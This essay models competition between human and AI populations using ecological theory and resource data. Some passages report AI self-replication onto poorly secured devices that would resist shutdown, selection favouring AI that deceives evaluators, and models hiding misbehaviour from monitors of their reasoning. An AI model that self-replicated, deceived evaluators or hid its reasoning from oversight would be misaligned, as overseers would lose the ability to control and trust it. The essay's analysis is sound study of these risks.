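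Counting running copies and measuring computing power can give very different pictures of an AI population. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), while one small model has 26 billion. If computing needs rise in proportion to parameters, one copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model uses as much computing power as about 190 copies of the small one. Gause could likewise count cells or measure their volume. Computing power is the better measure of what a population consumes, but the number of running copies is a better guide to how many tasks it can do at once.

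In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage is a set of instances that share an inherited pattern of behaviour, such as those of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year. Between 25 and 120 AI generations therefore pass in a human generation of 25 to 30 years.

For AI, doubling time can be much shorter than generation time, because a company can double the number of instances in an afternoon, but inherited behaviour changes only when someone trains a new model. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, treats training time and a fixed supply of computing power as the two main obstacles to runaway improvement in AI software.

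Short generations speed up replacement, but not always enough to make it sudden. Under the logistic law for shares, a type with a 10% advantage per generation needs 92 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the total. That is about 2,300 years for people and between 23 and 92 years for AI. Faster replacement would require a larger advantage or growth within a generation, as when a company switches all its hardware to a new model in a week.

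The growth rate also has to account for events that can hit every instance of a lineage at once, such as a shared fault or a coordinated shutdown. Suppose a lineage doubles in nine cycles out of ten and falls to a thousandth of its size in the tenth. The average instance leaves 1.8 successors per cycle, yet the lineage shrinks to about half its original size over the ten cycles, because nine doublings multiply it by 512 and the bad cycle divides it by 1,000. Lo and Zhao therefore define the growth rate as the average of the logarithm of growth, which is negative here. If each instance ran the same risk independently, a large lineage would grow by about 80% per cycle.

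### Estimates of the growth rate

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys twice as much work of a given standard every 3.2 months. If people's output stayed constant and AI spending did not fall, AI's share of such work could go from 1% to 99% in about three and a half years.

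That estimate measures output, which doesn't translate directly into numbers of AI instances. To the extent that costs fall because models improve, each unit of computing power does more, but the number of units stays the same, so the population hasn't grown by Lo and Zhao's definition. If we count running copies instead, it has grown only where smaller models replaced larger ones. The estimate also covers only abilities that AI already has, so it doesn't show how fast the cost of the hardest work is falling.

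The stock of hardware gives a more direct estimate of K. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, so would the number of instances of a fixed size. With a constant number of people, those instances would take 13.3 years to go from 1% to 99% of the combined population. Most of the difference between three and a half years and thirteen comes from the choice of unit, so a forecast of the doubling time for "AI" is hard to interpret unless it specifies what is doubling.

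Both estimates assume that people buy the hardware and decide what runs on it. AI that copied itself onto other people's machines could grow without anyone's investment. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, suggests that small models might do this on cheap household devices, with a doubling time of days. Small models could not yet complete the whole process, but the paper projected that by the end of 2026 they would match the ability of GLM-5.2, a larger open model that had succeeded in four of five trials on a simulated network.

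If the doubling time were three days, one infected device could become a million in 60 days. The Code Red worm initially spread more than a hundred times faster. A three-day doubling time means a growth rate of 0.23 per day, so the spread would stop if people cleaned or switched off about a fifth of infected devices each day. Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to be hard to remove because it has no central point to shut down. Its carrying capacity would be the number of poorly secured devices, regardless of how many chips were in data centres.

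Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Anthropic's own software launched the programs, which were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no password. These are good reasons not to treat the trial as a measurement of real-world spread, and the doubling time is a projection, not an observation. They are weaker reasons to dismiss the trend, since Zhou and Freeman described their tests as simplified and the projection is based on how quickly small models have improved.

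Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving a large model's hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention, and that few machines could run the most powerful models anyway. So for now, less capable models could more easily find somewhere to run.

### Whether identical copies count as many

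Instances of one AI model start out the same, unlike people, who differ in what they know and how they think. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more copies mainly adds speed, and that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly. In one of his examples, the AI company OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If that relationship held throughout, each doubling of AI use would have added about 7% more experiments. Because researchers use AI for more than experiments, this figure probably understates what the extra tokens achieved.

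Some evidence points the other way. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, with about 10,000 AI agents running at once. Many people credit the number of agents. But we can't tell from one success how many were needed, and the returns from adding agents could still diminish steeply if the last small gain was enough to solve the problem.

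Adding researchers brings diminishing returns even when they aren't copies of one another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress, because some work has to happen in sequence. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes.

Groups can also behave unlike their members. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments in which randomly paired agents built on the same model were rewarded for choosing the same word. Some groups settled on a word that their members individually disfavoured. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became effectively certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand. The competition equations assume that a thousand members have a thousand times the effect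 of one, but tests on a few AI instances may not show what a large population will do.

In *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, Variengien (2026) doubts that either weights or instances are the right unit for questions about power. He proposes treating a group of coordinating instances as something like a company or a state. Ten thousand instances that pursue one plan would then count as one actor in a conflict or a negotiation.

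Originality matters for discovery and coordination matters for conflict, but every copy counts in full in the competition equations, because the carrying capacity K and the competition coefficients concern the resources members use. An instance uses the same amount of chip capacity and electricity whether or not an identical one is running beside it.

### Does AI evolve by natural selection?

Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that offspring inherit those differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring survive. Copying an AI model's weights reproduces it exactly, so variation comes almost entirely from training new models, which inherit some of their predecessors' data, code or outputs. Lo and Zhao note that designers, rather than biology, determine how faithfully behaviour carries over. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality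 between humans and AI*, imagined the simplest case, in which parents' AI devices pass their algorithms to their children's devices.

Hendrycks argues that AI could displace people because natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and usually favours selfish species over those that help other species. The AI systems that spread would therefore tend to deceive people and gain power, even if nobody wanted this result.

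That argument is weakest in moving from selection to selfishness, because dogs are also the product of selection. In a talk, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry compared AI development with the domestication of animals. He doubts that even a fierce race between companies would make AI selfish or power-hungry, since the companies would select for helpfulness. An essay version at Human Progress explains that breeders kill dogs that attack people, or keep them from breeding. The essay defines domestication by whether people control an animal's reproduction, so it counts house cats as only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates.

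In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's claim. They agree that superintelligent AI could gravely endanger human societies if it went "feral", reproducing without human supervision.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026) between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. But they do not consider breeder scenarios safe. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers bred livestock for useful traits that did not affect people's ability to control the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may make it harder to control.

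The comparison with dogs has a serious problem, because breeders did not select dogs for planning or for understanding people's security arrangements. Domestication shows that selection by people can produce docile animals, but it offers little evidence about what happens when people select for traits that allow escape.

Boudry replies in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the evolutionary scenario should be taken seriously but is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that developers' current evolutionary methods, which vary prompts or whole models and keep the best, still rely on human benchmarks. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond in *Reply to Boudry* with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm.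 This principle can justify inexpensive precautions now, but it does not show how close the danger is.

By July the two sides disagreed mainly about timing. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore ask for measurable signs that a system has become able to evolve, since regulators cannot act on the words "breeder" and "ecosystem" alone. Such signs might include the proportion of a lineage's instances that somebody deliberately started, and whether that person could still stop them. These would differ between lineages. A developer closely controls a model that runs only in its own data centres. Once people can download a model's weights, no company controls where it runs, but people still choose to run it, which makes its position closer to that of the house cat.

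*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) raises a different objection, that language models have no motive to compete for resources. Organisms must constantly maintain themselves or die, and natural selection gave them drives that help them survive, whereas language models produce outputs for other people and take their goals from users' prompts. This may explain why current models did not start with an animal's drives, but it does not show that selection could never favour self-preserving behaviour. Selection does not require a motive, since in Lo and Zhao's model, behaviour that leads to more copies becomes more common whether or not any system aims to reproduce.

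Competitive replacement does not require AI to evolve. The Lotka–Volterra equations contain no inheritance or mutation. Cattle have displaced wild grazing animals from much of the world's grassland even though people decide which cattle breed. Evolution matters because it can change the equations' coefficients over time, including those that measure how much AI helps or harms people.

### Fitness among AI systems that design their successors

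Arguments about AI evolution often assume that fitness, meaning reproductive success, keeps rising. Biologists have a theorem to this effect, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. When offspring inherit their parents' fitness unchanged, mean fitness rises each generation by

(variance of fitness)/(mean fitness)

If half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's mean is 2.5. Variance is never negative, so mean fitness cannot fall if offspring have the same fitness as their parents. When they differ, the formula gains a second term, the average difference in fitness between offspring and their parents. In biology, harmful mutations usually make that term negative.

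The second term could be very large for AI systems that design their successors, because a new design may have little in common with the old one. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this process as a branching tree in which each program has fixed probabilities of producing various successors and no program appears twice. People control fitness by deciding how much computing power to give each program's descendants.

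Harris proves that fitness need not rise in this model and may fall to zero. Suppose each program can design only one successor, and each successor has half the fitness of the one before. All the programs running at any moment are then the same, so the variance is zero and selection has no effect. Harris acknowledges that it is hard to see why a capable AI would keep designing worse successors, though a temporary fall in fitness might be a step towards a better design. Still, the example shows that selection can't correct a bad line of designs unless better ones are running at the same time.

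A program's long-run success therefore depends on how well its descendants do. Harris measures this with a "lineage exponent", which averages the fitness of the descendants within each generation and then takes the geometric mean of those averages over many generations. If one design quadruples in the first generation and then holds steady, while another doubles every generation, they are level after two generations and the second is twice as numerous after three.

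Fitness approaches the highest value that the tree of designs can reach if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have some minimum chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which starts a line of descendants just like it. Harris calls this η-locking. A good design then cannot disappear merely because its successors are worse. Even if only one successor in a thousand is a locked copy, a line that grows twice as fast as its rivals makes up for this in ten generations.

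Exact copying is easy for software, so real AI systems could often satisfy the locking condition. A fixed standard of fitness is less realistic, because developers and customers change what they reward. A locked copy of a model that was popular two years ago may now receive hardly any computing power. The theorem also leaves out communication between AI systems and any changes to their designs in response to people or to one another.

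AI systems do not yet design their successors alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude, the company's AI model, wrote much of that code, while engineers directed and reviewed the work. People therefore still influence which designs appear and which receive computing power.

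Another of Harris's results bears on the comparison with domestication. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness beyond what its real ability earns, evolution favours both ability and deception. This happens even when people completely control reproduction, because they can select only on what they observe. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment with a similar outcome, in which strongly penalising misbehaviour visible in models' written reasoning led the models to hide it. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. That would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, but only for qualities that such tasks can measure.

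## Do humans and AI need the same limiting resources?

A competition coefficient measures how strongly one population holds back another but doesn't explain why. Gause estimated his coefficients by growing species in tubes, but nobody can run that experiment with people and AI. Resource-competition theory, which the American ecologist David Tilman developed from the 1970s on, starts from what each population consumes. In this theory, populations affect each other by lowering the level of a shared resource, so researchers can predict which will win by measuring each one alone.

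### The lowest level that sustains a population

Suppose a single resource, at level R, limits growth. Growth per member rises with R but levels off, while the population loses members at a constant rate m:

growth rate per member = μR/(k + R) − m

Here μ is the maximum growth before losses, and k is the resource level at which growth is half of μ. The population holds steady when growth equals loss, so μR = m(k + R). Solving for R gives the lowest level at which the population can maintain itself:

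R* = mk/(μ − m)

A population growing alone draws its limiting resource down to a level called R*. A rival with a lower R* can still grow at that level, and it keeps lowering the resource until the established population can no longer replace its losses. When populations compete for one limiting resource, the one with the lowest R* therefore wins, whatever the starting numbers.

The winner can be the slower grower:

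| | Fast population | Frugal population |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum growth (μ) | 2 | 1 |
| Half-growth level (k) | 4 | 1 |
| Loss rate (m) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R* | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Net growth when the resource is unlimited | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Net growth when R = 1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The fast population grows faster while the resource is plentiful, but the frugal one overtakes its growth rate when R falls below 2. Once the frugal population has reduced R to 1, the fast population shrinks by about 10% per unit of time until it dies out.

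Heavier losses reverse this result. If m is 0.8 for both, R* is 2.67 for the fast population and 4 for the frugal one, so the fast population wins. Gause's daily sampling similarly favoured the faster-growing *Paramecium*.

### How well the predictions have held

*Resource Competition between Plankton Algae* (Tilman, 1977) reports 76 long experiments that tested the theory on two diatoms, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*. Diatoms are algae that build their cell walls from silica, so they need silicate as well as phosphate. *Asterionella* won when phosphate limited both species, and *Cyclotella* won when silicate did. They coexisted when each was limited by a different nutrient. The theory also accounted for almost 75% of the variation in their relative abundance along a natural gradient in Lake Michigan, where far more than two nutrients could have mattered.

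*Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* (1981) tested whether the theory could predict a reversal in which species wins as temperature changes. Measurements of each species alone implied that *Asterionella* would displace *Synedra ulna* below 20°C and lose to it above that temperature, and both predictions were correct. The R* values in the last column below are calculated from the formula with an assumed loss rate of 0.25 per day. They leave out a minimum silicate level that the paper's own curves include.

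| Species and temperature | Maximum growth per day | k (micromoles of silicate per litre) | R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterionella*, 13°C | 0.80 | 2.1 | 0.95 |
| *Synedra*, 13°C | 0.75 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| *Asterionella*, 24°C | 0.66 | 10 | 6.1 |
| *Synedra*, 24°C | 0.75 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The species' maximum growth rates would have predicted the same winners at these two temperatures, so the reversal is weaker support for R* than it appears. At 20°C the two species' silicate needs did not differ measurably, yet *Synedra* won every time. The theory can explain this result if the difference was too small to detect, but it did not predict the result.

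Ecologists disagree about how often the theory has passed such tests. *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R\* Concept?* (2007) responded to a review that had counted eight experimental papers for the R* prediction and five against. It re-examined all thirteen and found that twelve supported the prediction and one was not a proper test. The reviewers, Miller, Burns and colleagues, replied in *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis* (2007). They agreed that most sound experiments favour the theory, but they had found relatively few sound experiments in the 1,333 papers they checked. Most of those experiments came from laboratories and involved freshwater algae or plants. So R* is well supported for microbes in controlled conditions, but applying it to people and machines is an analogy.

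### Two resources, two survivors

Two competitors can coexist if each is limited by a different resource and uses relatively more of that resource. The following numbers are invented, but they match Tilman's findings on which diatom copes better with which shortage.

| | Phosphate level needed | Silicate level needed | Use per unit of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterionella* | 1 | 3 | 1 phosphate, 2 silicate |
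| *Cyclotella* | 3 | 1 | 2 phosphate, 1 silicate |

If the incoming water contains 13 units of each nutrient, *Asterionella* alone would draw silicate down to 3 and leave phosphate at 8. *Cyclotella* can grow at those levels, so it can invade. The same arithmetic shows that *Asterionella* can invade *Cyclotella*, so both persist. If the two species swapped their patterns of nutrient use, each would deplete the nutrient the other needs most, and whichever species was established first would keep the other out. Hsu, Cheng and Hubbell (1981) worked out the conditions for each outcome in *Exploitative Competition of Microorganisms for Two Complementary Nutrients in Continuous Cultures*.

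If the silicate in the incoming water rises from 13 units to 43, *Asterionella* no longer runs short of it and multiplies until phosphate falls to 1. *Cyclotella* needs phosphate at 3, so it dies out, even though nobody took any silicate away from it. The extra silicate removed the shortage that had limited *Asterionella*.

More chips could affect people in the same way. As long as a shortage of chips limits AI, most of the world's land, water and power are left to people. If chips became abundant, AI would grow until something else ran short, and people might need that too. This argument relies on the theory's predictions about supply and consumption rates, which Miller and colleagues describe as especially undertested.

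### What people and AI each consume

| Resource | What people need it for | What AI needs it for | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Staying alive | Nothing | None directly, but food takes land and water |
| Fresh water | Drinking, crops, sanitation | Cooling, power stations, chip factories | Partial, and mostly local |
| Land | Crops, pasture, housing | Power supply, mines, buildings | Small now, potentially large |
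| Electricity | Pumps, heating, industry, hospitals | Running every instance | High |
| Chips | Convenience and industry, not survival | Running every instance | High for devices, none for survival |
| Minerals | Fertiliser, tools, wiring | Chips, wiring, solar panels | Partial, for example copper |

An overlap in resource needs matters only where the resource is limiting. At present, AI's growth is limited mainly by shortages of industrial goods. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a presentation by the International Energy Agency, lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and chip packaging as the bottlenecks for new data centres. People don't need memory chips to survive, but the power systems that supply homes and hospitals also need turbines and transformers, so the overlap already extends to that equipment.

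Human numbers do not currently follow resources as the theory assumes. People in rich countries have few children despite ample food. A modest fall in the supply of land or power would make people poorer long before it reduced their numbers, so R* applies directly to humans only near subsistence.

Electricity is the resource with the best figures. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and are projected to use about 950 TWh in 2030, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centres took about 1.7% of it. Consumption in data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50% in 2025. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people keep using AI for more demanding tasks, some of which use hundreds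 or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

Data centres' electricity demand is much more concentrated than their global share suggests. On the PJM grid, which serves 66 million people in the eastern United States, data-centre demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). If that added demand ran around the clock, it would use 613 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

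The water needed to cool data centres can be roughly estimated from the heat they produce. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing all the heat that data centres produced in 2025 this way would take about 0.7 cubic kilometres of water. That is about 0.02% of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres that people withdraw each year. Power stations and chip factories use additional water, but data centres at this scale still don't threaten the world's supply. A large one could strain the supply of a dry town.

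Data centres themselves take up little land. The IEA expects that by 2027 a refrigerator-sized rack of servers could have the same peak electricity demand as 65 households. Generating the electricity for data centres takes more land. Solar panels on a good site yield about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so producing 950 TWh a year would take about 2,700 square kilometres of panels. That is roughly the area of Luxembourg, not counting the gaps between rows.

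### Prices

So far, people have felt the overlap mostly in their electricity bills. PJM holds auctions that set how much power stations are paid to be available when demand peaks. *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), written for an Illinois consumer group, reports that the auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27. Customers of the state's two main utilities now pay 29% to 50% more for the supply part of their bills than two years ago.

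PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, puts their share of all wholesale power costs at only 9% for the year to August, when total costs were up 46%.

*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argues that data centres get too much of the blame for a rise of about 20% in bills. It attributes the rise mainly to PJM's auction design, and says errors in PJM's model of the grid cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations could be partly right, because the auction's rules determine how far a given shortage raises the price. According to the IEA, new demand can lower prices where a grid has spare capacity, because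 more customers then share the fixed costs. The competition coefficient would be negative in that case. The supply of electricity can also grow, because people can build more power stations, whereas Gause's cells had a fixed ration of food.

If they don't build enough, the outcome depends on who can pay. A rising price works like a falling resource level, and the buyer who can keep buying at the highest price has, in effect, the lowest R*. Suppose the AI instance from the earlier example, which earns $15,000 a year after running costs, draws one kilowatt. Its owner could pay an extra $1.71 per kilowatt-hour and still break even. The same increase would add $17,100 a year to the bill of a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours annually. The household would cut back first unless its income had also risen.

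Households can also vote, and regulators can change who pays. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked for PJM's December auction to be delayed until PJM's forecast left out data centres. The *Paramecium* in Gause's experiments had no such influence over how they were fed. How much this political power protects people depends on whether they keep it as AI's economic weight grows.

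### Sunlight, land and heat on Earth

AI's present use of land is tiny, but *P. aurelia* also started with 20 cells. Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, warns that solar panels could take over the land that grows food, leaving humans "paneled out". (Bardi wrote the essay with the AI model Claude.)

Solar panels would compete strongly for farmland, because crops turn well under 1% of the sunlight they receive into food. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Panels covering that area on a good site would supply about 80 kilowatts, enough to run 80 instances like the one above.

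The area of panels would have to double 12.5 times to grow from 2,700 square kilometres to about 16 million, the area of all the world's cropland. That would take more than sixty years at the pace the IEA projects to 2030, or about 21 years if all data-centre demand grew by 50% a year, as AI-focused demand did in 2025. Chips, money or customers could run out much sooner, so neither figure is a forecast. Still, the calculation shows that a share of 1.7% is not reassuring if growth continues.

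Solar panels for AI would probably fill deserts first. Bardi estimates that 30% to 40% of ice-free land suits people but is poor for solar power because it is cloudy, wet or too far north. He suggests that AI would leave this land alone, much as grass has high mountainsides to itself because trees cannot grow there. The comparison is too hopeful, because solar panels still work in Scotland, though less well, and data centres can also run on wind, water or nuclear power. Bardi concedes that AI could cover the poorer land too, but expects a scarcity of minerals to keep panels where the sun is strongest. If minerals became cheaper, the panels would spread further.

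Heat would be the next constraint. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, but the 950 TWh that data centres are projected to use in 2030 would add only about 0.0002 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The carbon dioxide people have added to the air traps a little over 2 watts per square metre. Data centres' electricity use would have to grow about ten-thousandfold, or double about 13 times, to match that. The limit also depends on the power source. Solar panels mostly use sunlight the ground would have absorbed anyway, though dark panels on pale sand absorb somewhat more. Nuclear power adds new heat but takes much less land. So a very large AI population on Earth could more easily spare either people's farmland or their climate than spare both. Chips can run at 80°C, so machines might keep expanding in a climate that people could not survive.

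### Energy in space

Bardi expects AI to move to space because it has far more energy than the Earth's surface and nobody lives there. A solar panel in space at the Earth's distance from the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre around the clock, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. Companies are already discussing data centres in orbit.

Cooling a satellite is awkward but possible. It has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it must radiate the heat. A surface at 27°C radiates up to about 460 watts per square metre from each side, and a square metre of orbital solar panel at 20% efficiency produces 272 watts. Each square metre of panel would therefore need about a third of a square metre of two-sided radiator, or more if sunlight or the Earth also warmed the radiator. Cost is harder to judge. Orbit removes the need for land and a grid connection,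 but it requires launches, makes repairs difficult and doesn't relieve the shortage of memory chips.

Cheap power in orbit would not by itself make AI give up resources on Earth. In the example at the start of this section, the fast population lost because its R* was 1.33 and its rival's was 1. If the fast population gains a private resource that adds 0.2 to its growth rate, its R* on the shared resource falls to 0.71 and it displaces its rival. A private resource protects the population that has it, and can also make that population a stronger competitor for shared resources. AI would gain this advantage if earnings from orbit paid for expansion on the ground. If nothing from orbit reached the ground, the AI instances there would compete as before.

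People would benefit if each chip sent into orbit meant one fewer on Earth. This trade-off is plausible while chips are scarce and are more profitable in space. It becomes less plausible once factories can make enough for both places. Then only a rule, or a lack of interest in Earth's resources, would keep AI from using land on Earth as well.

In any case, humans and AI would still compete for some materials on Earth. Solar panels need silicon and aluminium, and chips need copper, gallium, tantalum and other metals. The Moon and asteroids could supply some of these, but Bardi thinks it might still make sense for AI to mine some of them on Earth. In Bardi's scenario, AI takes whatever minerals are left, while people recycle the ruins of their old cities and live with poorer technology that supports fewer of them. Bardi calls this "peaceful coexistence" because humans survive, but their population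 still declines in absolute terms.

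## When can the weaker of two competitors persist?

In Bardi's scenario, people survive as the weaker competitor, living on whatever AI leaves them. Whether they can depends on how much weaker they are and how much their needs overlap with AI's. The ecologist Peter Chesson built what is now called modern coexistence theory around these two quantities. Its most cited statement is *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000).

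### Chesson's condition

The theory starts from the invasion test. Both populations persist if K₁ is greater than α₁₂K₂ and K₂ is greater than α₂₁K₁, which fits on one line:

α₁₂ < K₁/K₂ < 1/α₂₁

Multiplying all three parts by √(α₂₁/α₁₂) gives

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

where ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁) and κ₁/κ₂ = (K₁/K₂) × √(α₂₁/α₁₂).

The niche overlap, ρ, is the geometric mean of the two competition coefficients. It is 0 if at least one population has no effect on the other, and 1 if, on average, the populations limit each other as strongly as they limit themselves. The ratio κ₁/κ₂ compares their competitive abilities. It is above 1 when population 1 is the stronger competitor, either because it has the larger carrying capacity or because it limits population 2 more than population 2 limits it.

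Ecologists usually call κ₁/κ₂ the "fitness ratio". *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) suggests that this name may mislead, because the ratio is just what remains after one rearranges the inequality to isolate ρ. The ratio differs from the fitness advantage s and does not include either growth rate.

The weaker population persists if the ratio is below 1/ρ:

| Niche overlap (ρ) | Ratio the weaker population can tolerate |
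|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 |

In the earlier example, with carrying capacities of 1000 and 800 and coefficients of 0.5 and 0.6, the overlap is 0.55, so both populations can persist if the ratio is below 1.83. It is 1.37, so they do. Raising α₂₁ from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the limit to 1.49 and raises the ratio to 1.68, so population 2 dies out.

With Gause's coefficients for *Paramecium*, the overlap is exactly 1, which leaves no margin for the weaker species to persist. So the ratio of about 1.05 that *P. aurelia* gained from the daily sampling was enough to exclude *P. caudatum*.

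### Stabilising and equalising

Chesson's two quantities also give the growth rate of the weaker population when it is rare, which is r₂(1 − ρκ₁/κ₂).

| Niche overlap | Ratio | Growth rate of the weaker population when rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | −0.05r₂ |
| 1 | 1.01 | −0.01r₂ |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | +0.055r₂ |

The change from the first row to the second makes the competitors more equal, but the weaker one still disappears, five times as slowly. The change from the first row to the third makes each population limit itself more than it limits its rival, so the weaker one recovers whenever it becomes rare. Chesson called the first kind of change equalising and the second stabilising. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) explains that equalising alone cannot produce coexistence, but it can help where there is already some stabilisation. For example, with an overlap of 0.5, cutting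 the ratio from 2.5 to 1.5 lets the weaker population persist.

In UC Santa Barbara's *Scientists Demonstrate Importance of Niche Differences in Biodiversity*, the ecologist Jonathan Levine compared the two ideas to businesses. Companies whose products suit different tastes can all find buyers, which corresponds to stabilisation. Airlines that fly the same route for the same price are so evenly matched that none can win. If one airline cut its costs slightly, nothing in this arrangement would protect the others.

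Even if the weaker competitor is eventually excluded, a long delay can be valuable. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* notes that species that cannot coexist in the long run may still live together for ecologically meaningful periods, and it treats time to extinction as a measure in its own right.

It is harder to separate the two effects in practice than the algebra suggests. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, worked out both quantities for species that eat a range of foods, and found that almost any change in a species' diet alters both at once. Suppose two birds eat seeds that vary in size, and the first prefers seeds 0.5 mm larger than the commonest size. Each bird's diet has a spread of 1 mm around its preference, and the seeds themselves have a spread of 2 mm. Song and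 colleagues' formulas then give:

| Second bird's preference, above the commonest size | Overlap | Tolerable ratio | Actual ratio | Second bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 mm | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.011 | Dies out |
| 1.0 mm | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.08 | Dies out |
| 1.5 mm | 0.78 | 1.28 | 1.22 | Persists |

A slight difference in diet leaves the second bird worse off. A small shift changes the ratio of the birds' competitive abilities in proportion to the size of the shift, but reduces their overlap only in proportion to its square, so the second bird loses more in ability than it gains in protection. Song and colleagues therefore treat stabilisation and equalisation as summaries of competition's effects, and look for the causes in what each species consumes.

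### Coexistence through fluctuation

The models so far assume a constant environment. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked how dozens of species of floating algae can share a lake when they all need light and the same few nutrients. He suggested that conditions change before any species has time to exclude the rest.

Fluctuating conditions alone don't let the weaker competitor persist, because the species that does better on average would still win. The fluctuations have to help a species more when it is rare than when it is common. *Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) lists among the theory's main achievements disproving a popular belief that disturbances preserve diversity just by thinning out the competitors.

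A weaker competitor can persist through the storage effect. Suppose two kinds of tree fill a forest, a tenth of the adults die each year, and seedlings take the gaps in proportion to the seeds each kind produces. In odd years, each A tree makes four times as many seeds as each B tree. In even years, each B tree makes twice as many as each A tree. B is the weaker competitor, but when it is rare, it shrinks by only 7.5% in an odd year, because nine-tenths of its adults survive, and grows by 10% in an even year. It therefore gains about 1.75% every two years and persists. If every tree died each year, B would fall to a quarter of its numbers in odd years and double in even years, so it would halve every two years.

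Desert annuals do something similar with dormant seeds. Barabás and colleagues report that differences in which years the species germinate raise each species' growth rate when rare by about 0.06 per year in the Chihuahuan Desert and 0.05 in the Sonoran.

Competitors can also create the fluctuations themselves. Armstrong and McGehee (1980) discuss a proof that two species can persist on a single resource in a uniform, unchanging environment, as long as their numbers keep fluctuating. The rule that the lowest R* wins assumes that the resource settles at a steady level, but a living resource, such as prey, may repeatedly rise and crash.

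The frugal population from the earlier R* example has an R* of 1 but gains little from extra food once food is plentiful. Its rival grows at 0.4R − 0.5, so the rival's R* is 1.25 and it loses if the resource stays at 1. If the resource instead spends half its time at 0.25 and half at 4, the frugal population's average growth rate is zero and the rival's is 0.35, so the rival can invade. Both persist if the rival, as it becomes common, reduces the swings it benefits from.

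Differences between places can also let the weaker competitor persist. *Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities* (2026) simulated a newcomer that was at a disadvantage on average. The newcomer first declined, then built up in the patches where it happened to be doing well, and eventually established itself.

### How the theory has done in experiments

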